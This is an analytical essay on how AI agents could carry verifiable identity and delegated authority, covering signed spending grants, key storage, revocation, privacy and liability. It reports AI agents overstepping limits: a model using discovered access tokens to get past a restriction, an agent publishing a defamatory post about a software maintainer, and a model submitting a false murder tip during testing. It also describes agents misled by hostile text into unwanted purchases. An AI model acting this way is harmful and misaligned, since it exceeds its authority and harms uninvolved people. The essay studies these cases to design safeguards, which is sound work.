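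The usual remedy for constant approval requests is a standing policy, such as a monthly budget, under which the agent asks only about unusual actions. Each request avoided this way broadens the agent's authority, because the user must approve in advance actions it may never take. The agent also needs a good way to recognise unusual actions. South and colleagues warn that mistakes here either bring back the constant requests or let a serious action through unnoticed.

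Withdrawing a grant is the least developed part. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation in chains of agents "largely unsolved". Grants that expire quickly help, but a fast agent can do a lot in a few minutes, so the paper also suggests limiting the number of actions. If Marta's grant allows three purchases, a thief who gets both the grant and the agent's key can make at most three, even if the sellers learn of the theft late. The sellers would need a shared counter to enforce this, for the same reason they need one for the 200 euros.

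### When every signature is valid and the purchase is wrong

People who used personal certificates had to protect their keys from theft. An agent can also misuse a key that no one has stolen, because it acts on text written by other people, some of which may be meant to mislead it. An order it places after being misled still carries the right signatures, so the train company has no reason to refuse it.

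Limits written into the grant still hold in such a case, because ordinary software enforces them. South and colleagues therefore want firm restrictions on what an agent can reach, with plain-language instructions only as a supplement. A deceived agent could waste Marta's 200 euros on bad train tickets to Vienna, but it could not buy jewellery. The protection depends on how precisely the limit describes the task. Software can easily check whether a purchase is a train ticket from Brussels to Vienna, but not whether it is something the office needs.

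The limits also have no effect on an agent that never presents a grant. Some agents operate a web browser already logged in as the user. The activity appears under Marta's account, and the agent's clicks are hard to distinguish from hers. *AI Identity* describes a similar shortcut in which the agent reuses the user's OAuth token. Both shortcuts are easier for developers than a chain of grants, but they leave the seller with no record that an agent was involved.

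The outcome of a dispute over a wrong purchase may depend on the signatures. Flanagan asks who is responsible if an agent books a trip that exceeds the user's budget. If the budget were enforced as a limit, the train company would reject that order, so most disputes would be about purchases within the limit that the customer did not want. GLEIF's contributors think existing law is enough to settle who is liable, but that the evidence is missing. AP2 is meant to create a record, from the customer's intent to the payment, that nobody can later deny.

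Such a record protects an honest seller, but it could also be used against Marta, who approved a rule and never saw the ticket. Ellison and Schneier raised the same objection to early digital signature laws. For now, customers who pay through a card network can dispute a charge, so the signed grant is only one piece of evidence. A payment scheme that treated the signature as final would recreate the problem Ellison and Schneier described.

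### Who holds the agent's key

Somebody has to store the key that Larkspur's agent signs with. If Marta's phone or computer holds it, Larkspur can't act without her device, but the agent stops when the device is off. If Larkspur holds it, the agent can work all night, but anyone who breaks into Larkspur can use the grants of all its customers. *AI Identity* describes a compromise for the passwords and tokens an agent needs at other services, in which a separate vault stores them and gives the agent only a reference to each one. A misled agent can still ask the vault to use a credential, but it can't reveal the credential.

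This gets more complicated when a company runs many copies of an agent, as Larkspur may when it runs 10,000 at busy times. If they all share one key, a shop cannot tell which copy misbehaved, and cancelling the key stops all of them. If each copy has its own key, Larkspur must issue and cancel 10,000 keys, which software can manage but a person could not, and the shop needs some way to see that they belong to the same company. GLEIF's contributors expect agents to work in groups, often briefly, so the responsible company may have to issue and cancel credentials on the spot. They warn that systems which need an outside body to approve each new credential may be too slow.

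Programmers also leak the credentials their software uses. Ferry and Valadon's count of private keys exposed on GitHub included keys of all kinds, so it does not show how many belonged to agents. In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of businesses that used Drift. Google's security researchers said more than 700 organisations might be affected. Each business had approved Drift's access, probably once and long before, and had no part in how Salesloft stored the tokens.

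Access that nobody needs adds to the damage from such thefts. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* distinguishes between cancelling an agent's current access and removing the agent. After a cancellation, the agent's registration and links to other services may survive, so someone may be able to reactivate it. The paper recommends that companies treat an agent like a departing employee and have the central directory delete its identity and notify every connected service. This works if somebody notices that the agent is no longer needed, but the only person who knew what it did may have been an employee who set it up and then left.

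Private customers have no such directory. If Marta stops using Larkspur in March, she may forget the grant that lets it order her groceries. An expiry date would end the grant automatically, but a short expiry period would make her keep renewing grants she still wants, adding again to the requests she has to read.

### Does it help to bind agents to organisations?

Several of these proposals avoid certificates for individuals by certifying organisations instead. In *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, Kech (2026) argues that the law already assigns responsibility for agents, and that businesses lack only a fast way to prove which organisation is responsible for an agent and who authorised it. Kech runs GLEIF, which would be at the top of such a system, so the argument is in GLEIF's interest. The argument also fits the history of public-key infrastructure, which worked best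 for websites and inside organisations.

An organisation that runs agents has much the same advantages over individuals that websites had. Larkspur can enrol once and let thousands of customers use its agents, and Cloudflare can check signatures for many websites at once.

The division of costs is less favourable. Rijo reports that Cloudflare lists 14 problems that agents cause and argues that websites pay for nearly all of them. Checking chains of grants adds another expense for websites, while much of the benefit goes to the companies that sell agents. Websites can, however, refuse agents that do not sign, which gives operators a reason to adopt a scheme. GLEIF's contributors say that the economics of verification deserve as much attention as the technical design, which the sellers of personal certificates were late to recognise.

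The larger difficulty is that an organisation's credential identifies Larkspur, not Marta. The vLEI's chain can extend to an employee who buys train tickets for a company, because the company can certify the employee's role, but a private customer has nobody to do this. The train company has to accept Larkspur's statement that Marta asked for the ticket, or rely on her account provider or her bank. The individual's part of the proof now depends on a login, which is easier to handle but provides weaker evidence. A company with a valid credential may also be a shell with nothing to lose, as Birch warned.

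Some people have no organisation behind their agents. A programmer can run an agent on a home computer using a freely available model, without an operator like Larkspur. A small trader could obtain a Legal Entity Identifier but would have to renew it every year, and an informal group of neighbours who share an agent has no legal entity to register. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* found no popular protocol for agents that serve several people with different permissions, so the neighbours would also have trouble dividing up the agent's authority. When the agents of two private individuals trade a used camera, the system covers neither side. Reid and colleagues do not analyse such dealings, since they assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents.

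Domain names exclude fewer people, since anyone can rent one for a few euros a year, and the identifiers in KYA-OS are meant to work without a central provider. But someone who commits fraud can easily abandon an identity that everyone can afford, so a cautious shop would put little trust in it.

A person's own digital signature would fill the gap. Estonians and Swedes could already sign a grant of authority to an agent the way they sign contracts, if the agent software accepted it. For a 110-euro train ticket, a card payment is probably enough proof. For a loan or a lease, the other party will want to know that Marta herself agreed, and in most countries she still has no widely accepted key to prove it.

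## What would such a scheme leave ungoverned, and whom could it harm?

Even if Marta had a key that every shop accepted, and every agent carried a signed grant and a complete record, the scheme would work only where somebody asks for the credential, notices misconduct and can withhold business the other side wants. Many harmful acts occur where at least one of these conditions is missing. Gathering so much information about agents also creates risks for the people who use them.

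### Where losing a good name does not deter

A service that accepts anonymous visitors cannot turn an agent away for lacking an ID. Email inboxes, comment pages and tip lines are open by design, and an agent that does not declare itself can pass as a person. Someone who runs a freely available model on a home computer can have an agent use only these services and never register.

An agent can also use a credential that belongs to somebody else. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which its model Claude got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. In one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 came across access tokens in the settings of a local government's online property map and used them to query the server behind it. A credential check would not have stopped it, because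 the tokens were valid.

The threat of losing a reputation may not be enough to make an operator prevent harms much larger than that reputation is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator can spend 10,000 euros on a safety check that removes a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident costing other people 50 million euros. The check prevents an expected 50,000 euros of harm, five times its price. But if the operator would lose only its reputation, worth 2 million euros, skipping the check carries an expected loss of just 2,000 euros, so the operator saves money by skipping it. A bad record also comes too late for anyone the accident kills, though it can warn later customers.

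A good reputation matters only to someone who expects to keep using it. A shell company, an operator about to close, or a person acting out of spite may have no future business to lose.

A reputation record leaves out conduct that nobody sees or can judge. An agent might pass its user's medical details to an advertiser without the user finding out. A customer who loses money on an agent's investment advice often cannot tell bad advice from bad luck. When victims notice fewer offences, the penalty for each one they do notice has to be larger to deter misconduct.

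### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 the GitHub account crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request under a policy requiring human contributors, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, wrote that the request was clearly AI-generated and that the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

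An agent called "MJ Rathbun", running on the open-source program OpenClaw, wrote the attack. Shambaugh investigated it in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Public GitHub data showed that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the 1,100-word piece 8 hours after starting.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator said they gave the agent little supervision and, when it reported a comment on its work, usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The Shamblog puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an agent.

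The agent Rathbun had a lasting name and a public record, but neither restrained it. Its operator was running an experiment and had no customers to lose. Someone may even have profited from the scandal, because a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun appeared about two hours after the story spread. Shambaugh thinks an opportunistic outsider probably created it.

Rathbun's name was not linked to a responsible person. With such a link, Shambaugh could have demanded the post's removal the same day and would have known whom to sue. He might also have got the agent switched off sooner, since the operator kept it running for another six days.

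Whether the link would have prevented the attack depends on who wrote it. An operator who ordered the attack would have had to do so under their own name, and might have decided against it. If the agent acted alone, the link could have helped only by making its operator supervise it more closely from the start. A human posing as an agent would not have needed an agent ID.

Shambaugh contrasts the agent with Ars Technica, a news site that covered the story and attributed quotations to him that AI had made up. The site admitted the error, its reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 comments appeared under its statement. Shambaugh regards this as reputation working properly, because readers knew whom to blame, but the apology came after the false quotations had been published.

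### The false police tip

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out tasks on random web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny reports that the model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form. Its instructions prohibited logins, purchases, personal data and anything "destructive", but not submitting forms.

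The notification email went to a spam folder and no detective saw it. Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), though Anthropic says it told them on 8 October. By CBS's dates, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to tell the police, and none of that 81-day delay came from having to work out who was responsible.

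Anthropic has far more to lose than Rathbun's operator, but that did not prevent the tip, because nobody at the company had decided to send it. A signature would have shown the police who sent the tip, but only if someone had opened the spam folder. The website could have stopped the tip by rejecting every submission signed by an agent, provided the test software signed its requests. The police can hardly demand a signature from every visitor, since a witness to a murder may be afraid to give a name.

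Identity would have been more useful for the cleanup. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. If all 20 had carried the same signature, officials could have found them with a single search.

Preventing such acts requires limits on what the agent can do. Anthropic ended the test on the day it found the tip, and later turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The police called on AI companies to restrict their models, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*.

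### What a credential reveals about the user

A grant of authority can reveal more to a seller than the order does. When the train company checks the chain behind Farebird's 110-euro order, it sees that Farebird may spend up to 120 euros and that Marta allowed 200 for the whole journey. A seller who knows the limit can raise the price towards it.

Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who needs a flight under a certain price that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Their instructions to an agent might include all these details, whereas someone watching them browse airline websites would learn only that they wanted to fly.

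The danger grows when someone can combine records. If Marta's agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a landlord and a recruiter, anyone who obtains their records can link them and learn much about her life. But reputation depends on this kind of linking.

In the Rathbun case, the operator switched between models from several companies, so no company saw everything the agent was doing. A shared ID would have let the companies compare what they knew, but it would also let them do the same for a patient who uses one service for medical questions and another for work.

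### Who controls the register

DiResta argues that every way of issuing credentials gives somebody power over access. If people need a credential for work, banking or public services, they lose access to these when an issuer refuses them or a login fails. Government agencies have established complaint procedures, while customers of a private issuer may have only its terms of service, its support desk and arbitration. Private issuers also earn more if more services demand credentials. Their claims are not always reliable either. In leaked audio from 2025, the founder of Humanity Protocol, a private issuer, admitted that it had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs" as human.

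Identity systems also tend to spread beyond their first purpose. The United States introduced Social Security numbers in 1936 to keep records for benefit payments, and the paper card stated that it was not for identification. In 1943 the president ordered federal agencies to use the number in new systems that needed one. The tax authority adopted it in 1962, and banks had to collect it starting in 1970. Agent registration introduced for large payments could likewise become a condition for posting a comment. Many people would object. In a survey of Americans that DiResta helped run, more than 75 per cent said they would use credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25 per cent said they would for social media.

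Registration would be especially dangerous under an authoritarian government. Officials could use the register to find out what citizens ask their agents to do, or cancel the credentials of a journalist's agent. As people leave more errands to agents, cancellation would become more like punishment without trial. Democracies can also go too far. South Korea made users of large websites verify their real names until its Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012. It appears to have reduced participation more clearly than it improved behaviour.

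A country could limit the danger by registering only the agents of companies and public bodies. But that would have exempted Rathbun, whose operator was apparently a private individual.

### What the safeguards give up

Each of the usual safeguards against these dangers makes it harder to hold somebody responsible.

A pseudonym that is expensive to replace, such as one that requires a deposit, lets an agent build a record without revealing its user's name. Shops can refuse to deal with a pseudonym that has a bad record, but a victim who wants damages beyond the deposit has nobody to sue. An intermediary could hold the real name and disclose it for good reason. Someone would then have to decide whether an insulting blog post is reason enough, and the intermediary's files would become a target for thieves and governments.

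Selective disclosure lets a user prove one fact and hide the rest. Marta's agent could prove that 110 euros is within her limit without showing the limit. The train company would then have less evidence if she later disputed the purchase. If her agent also used a different pseudonym at each shop, a shop would not know about her bad conduct at the others.

With several issuers, no single one can shut a person out, but someone banned by one may be able to start again with another. The issuers could share a list of banned users, but whoever controlled that list would have much the same power as a sole issuer.

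A right of appeal protects people from bans based on false accusations or mistakes, but appeals take time. Suppose a banned operator's agents normally place 1,000 orders a day and an appeal takes 30 days. Delaying the ban until the appeal is decided would let a dishonest operator place another 30,000 orders, while enforcing it immediately would prevent an honest operator from placing as many. Allowing only small orders during the appeal would reduce the harm in both cases.

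DiResta favours combining several issuers with selective disclosure and workable ways to contest a decision. She also praises Estonia's audit logs, which let citizens see who has looked at their data and when. These measures can restrain a government that obeys its own courts. Where the government controls the issuers, the logs and the judges, they offer little protection, and people are safer if nobody collects the data.

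### What can fill the gaps

Legal liability can help people who never chose to deal with an agent. Shambaugh was not Rathbun's customer, so he could not take his business elsewhere, but he might have had a claim for defamation. He wants laws that make operators liable, require agents to be traceable to their owners, and make platforms enforce these rules. Verifiable identity helps victims find out whom to sue, and signed grants can help a court establish what the operator allowed.

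An operator held liable cannot pay more than it has. In the example of the 10,000-euro safety check, suppose the operator owns 5 million euros and has a reputation worth another 2 million. An accident could cost it at most 7 million, so skipping the check costs it 7,000 euros on average, still less than the check itself.

Compulsory insurance for the full 50 million would change the decision. A fair premium for this risk would be about 50,000 euros without the check and close to zero with it. The insurer has to verify that the operator carries out the check and know which agents the policy covers. A verifiable identity helps with the second task, and it would also let a hospital or bank refuse uninsured agents. But insurers have little past data for estimating a one-in-1,000 risk from a new kind of agent, so early premiums would partly be guesses.

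Testing before release can find dangerous behaviour that customers would be unlikely to notice. Anthropic traced most of the behaviour it disclosed to what it calls "persistence", a tendency to work around an obstacle instead of stopping. A developer can test for this tendency and change the training. A signed statement of the model version would help a service confirm that an agent runs on a model that passed the tests.

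Such a statement would have revealed little about Rathbun. Rathbun's personality came from a short file in plain English, which included the instruction "Don't stand down" and which the agent could edit. Shambaugh found no sign of the tricks people normally use to get past a model's safeguards. The whole agent would need testing, and retesting after each important change. The tests would also have to run in isolation, since the false police tip came from a test on live websites.

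Limits on access are the most direct protection against irreversible harm, because they work even if an agent has no reputation to lose. A service could let any agent read its pages but require a person's approval before an agent publishes a post, files an official form or makes a large payment. If the service can verify who operates an agent, it can relax these limits for operators it trusts. An agent could evade a rule that applied only to agents by posing as a human, so for the most dangerous actions the service would have to require approval or proof from every visitor, including people who have no credential to show.
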